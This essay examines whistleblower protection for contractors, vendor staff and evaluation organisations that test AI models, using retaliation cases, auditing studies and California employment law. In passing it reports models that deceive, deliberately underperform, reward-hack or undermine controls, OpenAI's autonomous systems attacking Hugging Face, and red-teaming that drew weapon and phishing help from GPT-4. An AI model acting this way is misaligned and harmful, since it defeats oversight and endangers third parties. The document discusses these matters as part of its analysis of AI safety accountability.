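# Retaliation protection for contractors and third-party evaluators in AI safety work

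## Who tests AI models from outside, and how whistleblower law works

AI companies let people who are not their employees test their models for dangerous abilities and failures. These testers include freelancers, staff of vendor firms, and researchers at independent evaluation organisations such as METR and Apollo Research. Some try to make a model fail or do harm, which is called red-teaming. Others measure what a model can do, or check the developer's own safety work.

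An outside tester may find a serious danger that the developer has not disclosed or dealt with. If she reports it, the developer can often retaliate, for instance by ending her contract, withdrawing her access to its models or suing her. Whistleblower laws exist to deter retaliation and to compensate people who suffer it. Most of these laws protect employees, and an outside tester is by definition not an employee of the developer. How much that matters depends first on what outside testers get to see.

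### What outside testers see

Developers bring in outside testers partly as a check on themselves. OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that outside assessments help validate its safety claims and guard against blind spots. Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants to answer publicly for its decisions but cannot publish everything that bears on them, because some of the material would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators therefore read safety information that the public cannot see and report their conclusions publicly.

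OpenAI described three kinds of outside work. Evaluation organisations run their own tests on early versions of a model, outside experts review the company's methods, and specialists try the model on tasks from their own fields. Before the release of GPT-5, outside organisations tested how well it could work autonomously for long periods, whether it deceived, and whether it could help with planning laboratory work or offensive hacking. Some outside testers had access that customers do not get. Those working on biology and cybersecurity received versions both with and without safety measures, and several organisations could read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, which may show signs that the model is deliberately underperforming. For GPT-5 and an earlier product, ChatGPT Agent, a panel of specialists worked through biological scenarios with a "helpful-only"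 model, which answers any request however harmful, and scored how much it would help a novice.

Until recently, most of this testing happened late and from outside the companies. Apollo Research wrote in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, similarly found in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that outside evaluators had mostly worked through external interfaces. In September 2026 the heads of several frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general models, promised to let evaluators work inside their companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of "employee-like access". The promise followed the news that OpenAI's autonomous systems had attacked Hugging Face, a platform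 for sharing AI models, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had begun to give such access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that studies whether advanced models could cause catastrophes. METR had already been reading Anthropic's confidential material for some time. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, drew on a version of the report with five passages missing from the public one, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. In November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), on the company's August report. Anthropic had again shared a private version, along with extensive other data. METR agreed that the models in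 question posed low catastrophic risks, but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the review, but METR could tell readers whether it had done so and whether METR's findings relied on the redacted material.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a smaller pilot. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, agreed to place staff at OpenAI for six weeks from early December 2026 to review the company's tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well on a task by a route its designers did not intend). The staff can use at least one internal-only model and read many transcripts from earlier training and test runs. OpenAI approves each staff member and decides on any request for more access. Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI may ask for redactions,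 and Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models. The full report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can also take disagreements over access or redactions to that committee. Transluce's public summary of the terms mentions no route to a government body, but the contract may contain one.

OpenAI named four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Transluce, METR, Goodfire and Apollo Research. Apollo is sending six people for four months to look for signs that models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them. Its announcement, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), stresses its right to explain publicly the limits on its work. NPR reported that if an OpenAI employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts the Apollo team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive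 conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list.

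The critics seem right that this falls well short of what an employee sees, and Transluce itself wrote that its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. But narrow access can be enough for whistleblowing. If a tester sees one alarming result and the developer's public account leaves it out, a regulator might badly want to know.

Her own employer will usually restrict what she can disclose as well. In a February 2026 account of its security practices, METR described six levels of confidentiality, animal codenames for unreleased models, and a rule that staff should not comment on developers based on non-public information. Evaluation organisations have good reason for this care, since developers will not share secrets with a body that leaks. METR has run pilot projects with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, as The Decoder noted in *After Hugging Face incident METR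 urges independent root cause investigations*, so it could plausibly lose access at several companies after a single lapse.

Partly because of that dependence, Huo (2026) reported doubts about the field's independence in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. More than a hundred researchers and practitioners signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which says that evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess and should take no payment that depends on their findings. OpenAI had already stated that it never makes payment depend on results. Neither rule covers access, which the developer can still grant, narrow or refuse.

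### Six positions

Outside testers stand in very different legal relations to the developer, and a law that helps one may do nothing for another. Six positions cover nearly all of them:

- (A) A freelancer whom the developer pays directly. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis of California's 2025 AI safety law by a legal research organisation, notes that frontier developers often rely on contractors for red-teaming and safety evaluations.
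- (B) An employee of a vendor or staffing firm that the developer hires. The firm pays her wages, while the developer uses her work and may direct it day to day.
- (C) An employee of an evaluation organisation that the developer pays. OpenAI offers payment to all its outside assessors, though some decline it.
- (D) An employee of an evaluation organisation that tests under an unpaid access agreement, a written agreement that lets outsiders use a non-public model or see internal information. Transluce's staff at OpenAI are in this position.
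- (E) The evaluation organisation itself, which signs the agreement and holds the access.
- (F) A researcher with only public access, who uses the released product as any customer does. OpenAI invites such people to report security flaws and rewards some of them through a bug bounty programme.

Some evaluators are hard to place in a single position. OpenAI counts free use of its models as a form of compensation. Transluce takes no payment for its pilot, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and supplies devices and desks. The pilot belongs under D because no money reaches Transluce or its staff, though a court might treat the free computing as compensation. Accenture, which Anthropic lists among its evaluators, is a large consulting firm, so an Accenture employee on that work could fit B or C. The same researcher may also move between positions by testing one developer's model for a fee and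 another's for free.

Testers who work for governments, such as those at the UK's AI Security Institute, fall under public-sector law. In the United States, that law includes the federal Whistleblower Protection Act.

### The five parts of a whistleblower law

LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* describes the standard case as an employee who notices that her employer is breaking the law and tells the authorities. If the employer could freely fire her for it, others would keep quiet. Legislators therefore limit when the employer can end her contract, and let her sue or complain to a government agency if the employer punishes her anyway. The United States has no general statute of this kind for private companies, but Congress has passed separate ones for particular industries and subjects, including railways, food and workplace safety. State statutes and court-made rules cover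 some of the rest.

In any industry, a whistleblower law has five parts: whom it protects, what they may report, whom they may report it to, what counts as retaliation, and what the victim must prove and can win. A tester has to meet the requirements of each.

Many statutes, including section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, protect only employees, and who counts as an "employee" is legally disputed. The California law matters a great deal here because most American frontier developers have their headquarters in the state. Other laws extend to contractors, volunteers or board members. A researcher at an evaluation organisation is that organisation's employee, so a law that restrains only her employer leaves the developer free to retaliate against her. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, identify this gap in the bill of that name now before Congress.

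The laws differ just as much in what they let people report. Section 1102.5 covers only violations of law. LawAI gives the example of a company that releases a model even though its own tests show that users could get it to give extremely effective help with making biological weapons. If that broke no law, section 1102.5 would not protect an employee who told the government. Illinois also protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, and California has since added protection for certain employees who report catastrophic AI risks. Most of these laws protect a whistleblower who turns out to be wrong, as long as she reasonably believed, or in Illinois believed in good faith, that what she reported was true.

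She must also report to the right recipient. Under section 1102.5, that can be a government or law enforcement agency, someone with authority over the employee, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The internal options are hard to apply to outside testers, because the developer's head of safety is neither their boss nor their colleague. An employee who takes the same facts to a newspaper may have no protection. A non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids her to pass on confidential information, may complicate matters further. Lawyers call a report protected when both its content and its recipient meet the law's conditions.

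Definitions of retaliation come mostly from employment. The bill in Congress would forbid an employer to discharge, demote, suspend, threaten, blacklist or harass a whistleblower, or to discriminate against her "in any other manner". A developer cannot demote someone it never employed, so outside testers' protection would depend almost entirely on how broadly a court read that last phrase.

The remedies were also designed for employees. A successful whistleblower can typically get her job back, recover lost wages and claim damages for other losses, and the bill would double the back pay. Reinstatement and back pay may be worth nothing to a tester in position D, who never earned wages from the developer. In California, the state can also fine an employer up to $10,000 for each violation. LawAI calls that meagre, given that the state's AI law defines a large frontier developer as one with more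 than $500 million in annual revenue. California law also allows court orders to stop the retaliation, which would probably worry such a company more.

### The contributing-factor test

Before she wins anything, a whistleblower has to connect what happened to her with what she reported. Employers seldom write down that they fired someone for speaking up, and they can usually point to some other reason. Many modern American whistleblower laws deal with this through the contributing-factor test, which works as follows:

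1. The whistleblower shows that she made a protected report and that the employer knew of it or suspected it.
2. She shows that the employer then took action against her of a kind the law forbids.
3. She shows that her report was a contributing factor in that decision, meaning that it played some part. It need not have been the main reason. The standard of proof is a "preponderance of the evidence", which means more likely than not.
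4. The burden of proof then passes to the employer, which must show that it would have done the same thing if she had never made the report. In California the employer must show this by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than the one she had to meet.

Suppose a company lays off a tenth of its staff, including an engineer who had reported a safety problem. Under the contributing-factor test, she has to show only that her report helped put her on the list, even if the layoffs were genuine. Her evidence might be the timing or a manager's emails. The company then has to prove that it would have chosen her anyway, for example by showing that it closed her whole team. A stricter test would require her to prove that she would have kept her job if she had not made the report, and the company would hold most of the records that could prove it. Gitau and colleagues count the contributing-factor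 test as best practice, and the bill in Congress adopts it.

### An invented example

The following case is invented, and it shows how these rules would work for a real tester.

A large frontier developer in California signs an unpaid access agreement with a nonprofit evaluation organisation. The agreement includes a confidentiality clause. One of the organisation's researchers, a biologist in position D, tests a model before its release and finds that it gives serious help with making a biological weapon. The organisation passes the result to the developer. Some weeks later the developer releases the model with a published safety report that covers other biology tests but omits this one. The researcher writes twice to her contact at the developer to ask why and gets no answer. She considers telling a regulator.

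She could be mistaken about what the omission means. The developer may have repeated the test with its safeguards on and found that the model no longer gave the dangerous help, or it may have informed the government privately. She cannot tell whether it did either, and knows only that the public document leaves out a result she trusts.

Gitau and colleagues list selective reporting of test results among the things researchers in her position could notice, but they give no actual example. METR's reviews for Anthropic at least show that evaluators sometimes have both the private and public versions of a safety report.

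The researcher has no contract with the developer; her employer signed the access agreement. If she goes to the regulator and the developer ends that agreement in response, her employer loses access and she loses her project, even though nobody has fired her.

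## How developers can retaliate against outside testers, and what that does to risk reporting

In the invented example, the developer ends an access agreement, and the biologist loses her project but keeps her job. Much of the retaliation a developer can use against an outside tester is similarly indirect, because the developer controls things she needs, such as a contract, access to a model or her employer's goodwill.

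### Means of retaliation

The table lists the main ways developers can retaliate and the outside testers each can affect: a freelancer (A), a vendor's employee (B), staff of a paid (C) or unpaid (D) evaluation organisation, the organisation itself (E) and a researcher with only public access (F).

| What the developer does | Whom it reaches | Why motive is hard to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Ends a contract or lets it run out | A directly, E if the developer pays it, B and C through their employers | Projects end all the time, and a client rarely has to explain why it did not renew |
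| Withdraws access to a model | A to E | The developer can cite security, cost or the end of a test period |
| Suspends an account | F above all | Test prompts look like misuse and may really break the terms of use |
| Asks an employer to take a named person off the work | B, C and D | The request may leave no written trace, and the employer makes the formal decision |
| Blacklists a person or organisation | A to F | Nobody sees the invitations that never arrive |
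| Cuts funding or free computing | E directly, C and D through their employers, F if she has a grant or credits | Funders change their priorities for many reasons |
| Threatens or starts legal action | A to F | The developer may have a real claim, for instance for breach of confidence |

Ending a freelancer's contract is the closest equivalent to firing an employee, but often the developer need only leave her out of the next project. If the tester works for a vendor, the developer may drop the whole vendor, and hundreds of her colleagues would lose their work too. Vendors therefore have a strong reason to keep their staff quiet, even if the developer never asks them to.

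Evaluation organisations have most to fear from losing access, since they cannot test unreleased models without it. A developer can also make access worse without ending it, for example by allowing one week with the next model instead of four, or by hiding the chain of thought it showed last time. If the two sides negotiate new terms for every model, the organisation has no fixed entitlement to compare them with. Individual testers have the same problem. If OpenAI declined to approve a Transluce researcher for a later project, she might never learn why.

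The contributing-factor test, which requires showing that a report contributed to the retaliation, is harder for an outside tester to meet than for an employee. An employee's job normally continues, so a company that ends it suddenly is expected to give a reason, and her performance reviews may contradict that reason. A tester's six-week pilot would end on schedule whatever she reported, so its end alone doesn't suggest retaliation. If she works for a vendor, she would also have to find out what the developer told the vendor, and that conversation may have taken place by phone.

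Retaliatory motive is hard to prove even for employees. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee and said her departure was unrelated to her concerns. She denies the accusation, and people outside the company cannot tell who is right. She at least had a stated reason to dispute, which an outside tester may not get.

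### Documented cases

In most of the known disputes, the two sides agree on roughly what happened but disagree about why. The dispute closest to safety testing concerns Nathan Labenz, an entrepreneur who tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release and published his account, *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, in November 2023. His company was an OpenAI customer, and he got early access to the model in August 2022. He asked to join the safety review and became one of about thirty red-teamers, working for two months without pay, though he later heard that others got $100 an hour. He doesn't fit any of the six positions exactly, because he dealt with OpenAI directly, like a freelancer, but had no fee to lose.

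The first version of GPT-4 that Labenz tested would try to satisfy any request, however harmful. OpenAI expected a later version to refuse dangerous requests, but it did not refuse when he asked how to kill as many people as possible. He still supported GPT-4's release, but he warned OpenAI that it did not have the model under control and that the next generation might be too dangerous to release without advances in safety. When he asked whether the company had set any conditions for release, it would not tell him.

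Labenz then consulted a few friends in AI safety research, and on their advice he spoke to a member of OpenAI's board. She had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 but had never used it. Another red-teamer he had consulted told OpenAI's staff, and they removed Labenz from the project. By his account, they said they did so because he had been talking to people outside OpenAI.

That reason has some basis, since Labenz had discussed an unreleased model with friends while rumours about it were circulating. But within a short time of those conversations he also took a safety concern to a director, which is about as responsible a step as a tester can take. If the contributing-factor test had applied, he would have had to show that OpenAI's staff knew or suspected that he had approached the director, which his account leaves unclear, and that the approach played some part in the decision to remove him.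 OpenAI would then have had to prove that it would have removed him for the other conversations alone.

Most of the other disputes involve raters, who score and correct a model's answers. They usually work for vendors (position B), and their work overlaps with safety testing because they look for harmful and misleading answers. In May 2023 Ed Stackhouse, a rater at the vendor Appen, wrote to Congress that the pace of the work could make Google's chatbot Bard "faulty" and "dangerous". On 31 May Appen dismissed Stackhouse and five colleagues. *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors* (Alba, 2023) reported that Appen cited "business conditions", although it had just sent the workers several emails offering bonuses for longer hours.

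In *Workers Behind Google Search & Bard Results Illegally Fired for Speaking Out* (2023), the Alphabet Workers Union announced that it had filed charges against Google and Appen, as joint employers, with the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that enforces workers' right to organise. Nine days later Appen told the six fired workers they would get their jobs back with back pay, according to the union's *Huge Win for Google Workers Union* (2023). Google told Alba that it was not the workers' employer and that the dispute was between them and Appen. Appen did not answer Alba's questions.

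This is the closest any of these workers came to vindication. But nine days is too short for a ruling, and Appen may have found it cheaper to rehire six people than to fight the charges. The charges also rested on the right to organise over working conditions. A lone tester who reported a dangerous result, but had no complaint about her pay, might not have been able to use that right.

In January 2024 Google ended all its contracts with Appen, which had depended on them for about a third of its revenue. In *Appen Contractors Speak Out Against Contract Cancellation* (2024), the union said it expected the decision to affect at least two thousand workers. The cancellation shows how much business a vendor can lose at once when a single client leaves, though the timing does not link it to Stackhouse's letter, which was eight months old by then.

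Raters at another Google vendor, GlobalLogic, have made similar allegations. In early 2025 Ricardo Levario circulated a union survey about pay and conditions. *Alphabet AI workers were illegally silenced about pay, complaint alleges* (Eidelson, 2025) describes a union complaint alleging that the company then restricted such discussions on its internal channels and dismissed him for breaking the new policy. Google said that GlobalLogic's parent company, Hitachi, employed the raters and was responsible for their conditions. That August more than 200 contractors on Google's AI products lost their jobs, and workers alleged that the cuts were part of an effort to silence protests. One of them, Andrew Lauzon, asked for a reason and was told only that there was a "ramp-down on the project", HR Grapevine (2025) reported. He could not check that explanation. A large layoff can conceal the removal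 of a few particular people, though vendors also cut whole teams when a project shrinks.

In 2023, with a union election pending, a team member said that the group working on Accenture's contract for Google would shrink from about 130 people to 40 in the United States, and that they had to train their replacements abroad. The union accused Google of retaliating (Fortune, 2023). In April 2026 the NLRB treated Google and Accenture as joint employers and ruled that Google had illegally refused to bargain with Accenture staff, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Can Challenge Joint Employer Status After NLRB Ruling* (2026). The ruling did not find that the cuts were retaliation. Google disputes that it employs the Accenture staff and can now take that question to court.

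In the largest case, workers at Sama, a Nairobi firm that labelled video for Meta, told two Swedish newspapers in February 2026 that they had watched footage from Meta's smart glasses of people undressing, having sex and using the toilet. Less than two months later, Meta ended the contract. The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract* sets out the rival accounts. Meta said Sama did not meet its standards, but would not say which ones. Sama said nobody had told it of any failure. Naftali Wambalo, a co-founder of the Africa Tech Workers Movement, alleged that Meta was punishing the workers for speaking out. Meta did not respond to the allegation.

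Sama gave 1,108 people six days' notice. It said it had tried and failed to keep the work, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). It began to liquidate in November, according to Perrigo's *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (2026), so a worker who now proved retaliation would have no job to return to. The timing makes Wambalo's allegation plausible. A company whose contractor has just described private footage to the press might also want a different contractor to protect confidentiality, but that too would be a response to the disclosure.

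Companies have closed the accounts of researchers who had only public access. In August 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers studying political advertising on the platform. Facebook said the researchers' browser tool collected users' data without permission, and cited a Federal Trade Commission privacy order. The researchers said Facebook wanted to silence them, and a Commission official replied publicly that the order allowed exceptions for good-faith research. In AI, *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem* (Marcus and Southen, 2024) reports that the image generator Midjourney banned Southen after he published evidence that it reproduced film stills, and banned him again when he opened a new account. Neither dispute concerned a catastrophic risk, but a developer could close a safety researcher's account just as easily. A safe harbor, a promise or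 rule that shields good-faith testing from lawsuits and suspensions, would address this threat directly.

The known legal demands on AI nonprofits have gone to advocacy groups. In August 2025, OpenAI subpoenaed Encode, which had worked on California's AI safety bill, SB 53, and its general counsel, Nathan Calvin. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reported that Calvin accused the company of intimidation. In a statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15*, Calvin said that a sheriff's deputy came to his door at dinner time and that OpenAI wanted all his private communications about the bill. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, denied the accusation. According to The Decoder, he said that the subpoenas were part of the company's lawsuit with Elon Musk, in which Encode had taken Musk's side, and that OpenAI was looking for conflicts of interest and ties to competitors.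 His account is a good explanation for questions about Encode's funding and contacts, but a weaker one for demanding messages about a state bill.

In 2025, the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports AI company insiders who raise concerns, ran a campaign asking AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. One company sent it a cease-and-desist letter, according to The Information. The company has not been named, and its reasons are not public. The sums in such disputes can be large. Louise Haigh, a British member of parliament, said that Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Meta policy director, faced a $50,000 fine each time she broke an order against disparaging the company. Meta replied that she had voluntarily signed the agreement behind the order.

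The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, lists the Wynn-Williams dispute in its record of whistleblower and retaliation incidents at eight developers up to November 2025. The incidents it describes involve the companies' own staff.

In the disputes described here, no court or agency has found that a developer punished an outside tester for a safety report, and none of the disputes involves an evaluation organisation punished for one. Perhaps developers do not retaliate in this way, since they invite evaluators partly to gain credibility and would lose some of it if a respected organisation walked out and explained why. Cases could also be missing because there are few evaluation organisations, and one that lost access might well stay silent in the hope of getting it back.

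### The argument that the gap hides catastrophic risks

Advocates of wider protection think that the gap in the law is unfair to some testers and may also hide catastrophic risks. Their argument assumes that outside testers learn of dangers regulators do not know about, that fear of reprisal keeps some testers quiet, that legal protection would lead more of them to come forward, and that someone would act on their reports.

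The argument for legal protection assumes that outside testers find serious undisclosed dangers, that fear of retaliation suppresses some of their reports, that a law would lead testers to make some of those reports, and that officials would act on them. Weaknesses in these assumptions compound. Suppose, for illustration, that testers find twenty such dangers in a decade. If fear suppresses reports of ten, a new law leads testers to report two of those, and officials act on one, the law has made a difference in one case. That case could still justify the law if the danger was a model that helps people make a biological weapon.

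### What outside testers know and regulators do not

Outside testers see dangerous abilities early. In 2022, about fifty academics and experts tested GPT-4 for OpenAI over six months. One of them, the chemical engineer Andrew White, got the model to suggest a compound that could act as a chemical weapon, according to the Financial Times' *OpenAI's red team* (2023). Labenz's account suggests that what testers find may not reach even the developer's board.

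The American government also seems poorly placed to check developers' claims itself. The Institute for Security and Technology surveyed 111 national security experts between late April and mid-July 2026 and published the results in *Safety Takes a Back Seat*. Cybersecurity Dive reported that a key finding was that the government lacks the ability to verify frontier developers' claims. This is expert opinion rather than an audit of what agencies can do, but it fits the way METR works. METR has seen unpublished passages of Anthropic's risk reports because Anthropic chose to share them.

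Early knowledge of a model's risks sometimes reaches the public or governments. White described his results to a newspaper a month after GPT-4 came out. Some governments also test models themselves, including the UK through its AI Security Institute, and a developer may brief officials privately.

A harder objection is that protecting outside testers adds little if the developer's own employees would go to the authorities anyway. Employees usually know whatever the outside tester knows, because she reports her results to them, and some of them now have legal protection in California. But employees have a lot to lose. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) cites self-reported figures that put median total pay for Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, put nearly $2 million of equity at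 risk by refusing to sign a non-disparagement agreement, though OpenAI backed down after press coverage. An outside tester usually has no such stake, so she may be readier to speak.

The key question is therefore how often an outside tester is the only person both able and willing to report a danger. Nobody seems to have measured this. None of the cases above is a confirmed example of an outside tester knowing about a catastrophic danger that the authorities did not. Even Labenz, who was alarmed about future models, thought GPT-4 was safe enough to release.

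### Whether fear of reprisal suppresses reports

Labenz provides direct evidence that worry about a developer's reaction can discourage a tester from reporting a risk. He had written a prompt that got GPT-4 to carry out spear-phishing, which is fraud using messages tailored to the victim, and it worked on every version of the model until late 2023. He kept this quiet for about a year, partly because he did not want to help criminals and partly because he worried about damaging his relationship with OpenAI. The danger was far from catastrophic, and one person's admission cannot show how common such silence is. Several of the raters who spoke to Alba would not give their names because they feared for their jobs, but most of their complaints were about pay and workload.

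The best experimental evidence comes from pollution control. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. These plants had to commission pollution audits, and each chose and paid its own auditor. The researchers left about half the plants under that system. For the rest, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid these auditors more for accurate readings.

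Auditors under the old system reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate air pollution, but repeat measurements put the true share at 59%. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit, and the plants they audited cut their emissions.

The comparison with AI is worrying because the plants did not have to threaten anyone: auditors who wanted to keep their clients could work out for themselves which readings to report. Evaluation organisations also depend on the companies they assess, at least for access. But the Gujarat auditors were commercial firms selling a certificate that the plants needed, whereas bodies such as METR exist to find problems and would lose much of their purpose if nobody trusted them. Some also refuse payment from the companies they assess.

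The difference in what they measure probably supports the pessimists' view. An engineer can return to a chimney and repeat a reading, but whether a model gives "serious" help with a weapon is a matter of judgement. An evaluator could therefore soften her conclusion without stating anything false, and few people could catch her.

Fear of retaliation does not always keep outside testers quiet. METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic over the early warning threshold. However, the disagreement was fairly mild and Anthropic had invited the review, so the case is little evidence of what a smaller organisation would do with a finding that could stop a release.

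The experiment also tested none of the remedies that a whistleblower law provides. It simultaneously changed who chose the auditors, who paid them and who checked their work, so nobody can say how much each change contributed. It provides good evidence for assigning auditors independently, but hardly any that a right to sue would have had the same effect.

### Whether legal protection would bring more reports

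Evidence on this premise comes mostly from corporate fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 and identified who exposed each one. Employees exposed 17%, outside auditors 10% and the Securities and Exchange Commission 7%. In 82% of the cases where the employee who spoke up was named, that person lost their job, left under pressure or ended up with significantly different duties.

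The study also found that employees revealed 41% of the frauds in health care but only 14% of those in other industries. Health care fraud often cheats the government, and American law lets a person who exposes such fraud sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money. The difference suggests that insiders respond to incentives, but the incentive here was a reward, sometimes a very large one, while most proposals for AI testers offer only protection. Health care also differs from other industries in ways that could explain part of the gap.

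Advocates often say that whistleblowers surface 40% of fraud in other industries, while internal audits surface only 16.5%. Ganz and Koch give these figures in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, taking them from Sonia Katyal's 2018 law review article, *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. The figures match those in the 2016 *Report to the Nations* by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body that gathered 2,410 cases from fraud examiners around the world. Tips led to the discovery of 39.1% of those frauds, and internal audits to 16.5%.

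Tips include much more than whistleblowers' reports. About half came from employees, and the rest from customers, vendors, anonymous senders and others. Employees' tips therefore uncovered about a fifth of the frauds (half of the 39.1% uncovered by tips), close to the 17% that Dyck, Morse and Zingales found. Vendors, who most resemble outside testers, sent about a tenth of the tips and so uncovered roughly 4% of the frauds.

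Most of the association's cases involved people who stole from their own employers, so the organisation that received the tip was usually the victim and had reason to welcome it. A developer that conceals a test result has reason to discourage reports of it. The figures also count only detected frauds and do not compare tipsters who had legal protection with those who lacked it. They support the conclusion that insiders often know things auditors miss, but they cannot show how many more people would speak if the law protected them.

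Protection would probably help some testers more than others. A freelancer who lost a known sum could recover it as damages, and a vendor's employee could get her job back if the vendor still exists. Labenz feared losing a relationship, and a court can't order a company to feel goodwill toward someone. An evaluation organisation might win its case against one developer and then find other developers slower to invite it in.

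Fear of retaliation may not be the main obstacle to reporting. Ganz and Koch's guide calls the belief that nobody will act "the primary deterrent" to whistleblowing. It gives no source for this, but if it is right, protection alone would change little.

A better argument for this premise, though nobody has tested it on AI evaluators, is that a law could change what evaluation organisations let their researchers report. Managers, and often lawyers, must decide whether a researcher may take a finding to a regulator, and a cautious lawyer might now advise against it. A statute that clearly allowed the report would change that advice for everyone in the organisation, including people who would never have defied their employer. The law might then lead to more reports even if nobody ever sued for retaliation.

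### Whether anyone would act on the reports

AI company employees seem to doubt that reporting to the government would work. *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, by Ganz and Koch, cites an AIWI survey of frontier developers' employees in which every respondent was "Not Very Confident" or "Not Confident At All" that the government would understand and act on their concerns. The article does not give the sample size or explain how AIWI found the respondents. Koch founded AIWI, which campaigns for better protection, and employees who distrust official channels may be more likely to answer its survey. The survey also measured only what employees expect, and officials might respond better than that.

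AIWI has since invited staff at six developers to take another survey, designed with Coventry University, about barriers to speaking up. AIWI plans to publish a report. Only employees can take part, so the results will not show what outside testers think.

Officials can move quickly in a field they know. After the Sama workers' disclosures appeared in late February 2026, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office wrote to Meta in early March to ask how the company handled the footage, and Kenya's data protection commissioner opened an investigation. The workers, who were vendor staff (position B), had gone to the press rather than to a regulator, but their evidence still reached officials who had the powers to use it.

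A warning about a catastrophic AI risk would be harder to handle than a complaint about footage of a stranger in the toilet, which anyone can understand. To judge a report that a model helps with biological weapons, an agency needs access to the right version of the model and people who can repeat the test. If the government cannot verify what developers claim, it may also struggle to verify what a tester claims about them. Ganz and Koch wrote that the expertise barely existed in California's government, although the attorney general's office had announced that it was hiring an AI expert. They expect SB 53 to force the state to develop that expertise, which is plausible, and protected reports might speed this up by giving officials real cases to work on.

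Expertise alone would not have been enough to get Labenz's report acted on. It had already reached one of OpenAI's directors, who looked into it. OpenAI's staff told her he was not to be trusted, and she wrote back to thank him and say she would handle the matter internally. Discrediting a tester punishes the tester and gives whoever receives the report a reason to set it aside.

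## Why laws that protect employees miss most outside testers

Labenz probably could not have sued OpenAI for removing him, whatever its reason, because he was unpaid and American whistleblower law mostly covers paid employees. Staff of vendors and evaluation organisations are paid employees, but most statutes protect them only from retaliation by their own employer.

### When a freelancer counts as an employee

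American law has no single definition of an employee, and many federal statutes use the word without defining it. Courts then apply a common-law test, which judges developed case by case and the Supreme Court endorsed in *Nationwide Mutual Insurance v. Darden* (1992). The main factor is how much right the hiring company has to control how the worker does the job. Judges also consider who supplies the tools, how long the relationship lasts, how the company pays and whether the work is part of the company's regular business, and no single factor is decisive.

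California uses a stricter test, called the ABC test after its three parts. The state's Supreme Court adopted it for wage rules in *Dynamex* (2018), and the legislature extended it to the whole Labor Code from 2020. Anyone who provides labour or services "for remuneration" counts as an employee unless the company that hired her proves all of the following:

1. She is free from the company's control over the work, both in her contract and in practice.
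2. The work lies outside the usual course of the company's business.
3. She customarily runs an independent trade or business of the same kind as the work.

Suppose a developer pays a university biologist $100 an hour to red-team a model from her home in San Francisco. If she chooses her own hours and methods, the developer may satisfy the first part of California's ABC test. The second part is harder to satisfy because a company that trains frontier models also has to test them, and its own staff do much of the same work. The developer would probably fail the third part, because a biologist who has never tested models for anyone else has no testing business. She may therefore be an employee even if her contract calls her an independent contractor.

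The developer could invoke two exemptions in the Labor Code. One covers certain dealings between businesses and could apply to a consultant with her own firm and several clients. The other covers "data aggregators", organisations that gather feedback on products from people willing to give it, and a developer might argue that red-teaming is paid feedback. To use the second exemption, the developer would have to show that the tester controlled the content of her feedback, could refuse requests without penalty and earned at least the minimum wage. If it did, a court would apply an older California test that, like the federal one, centres on control. The argument seems untested for AI red-teaming, and it looks weaker the more closely the developer directs what the tester tries.

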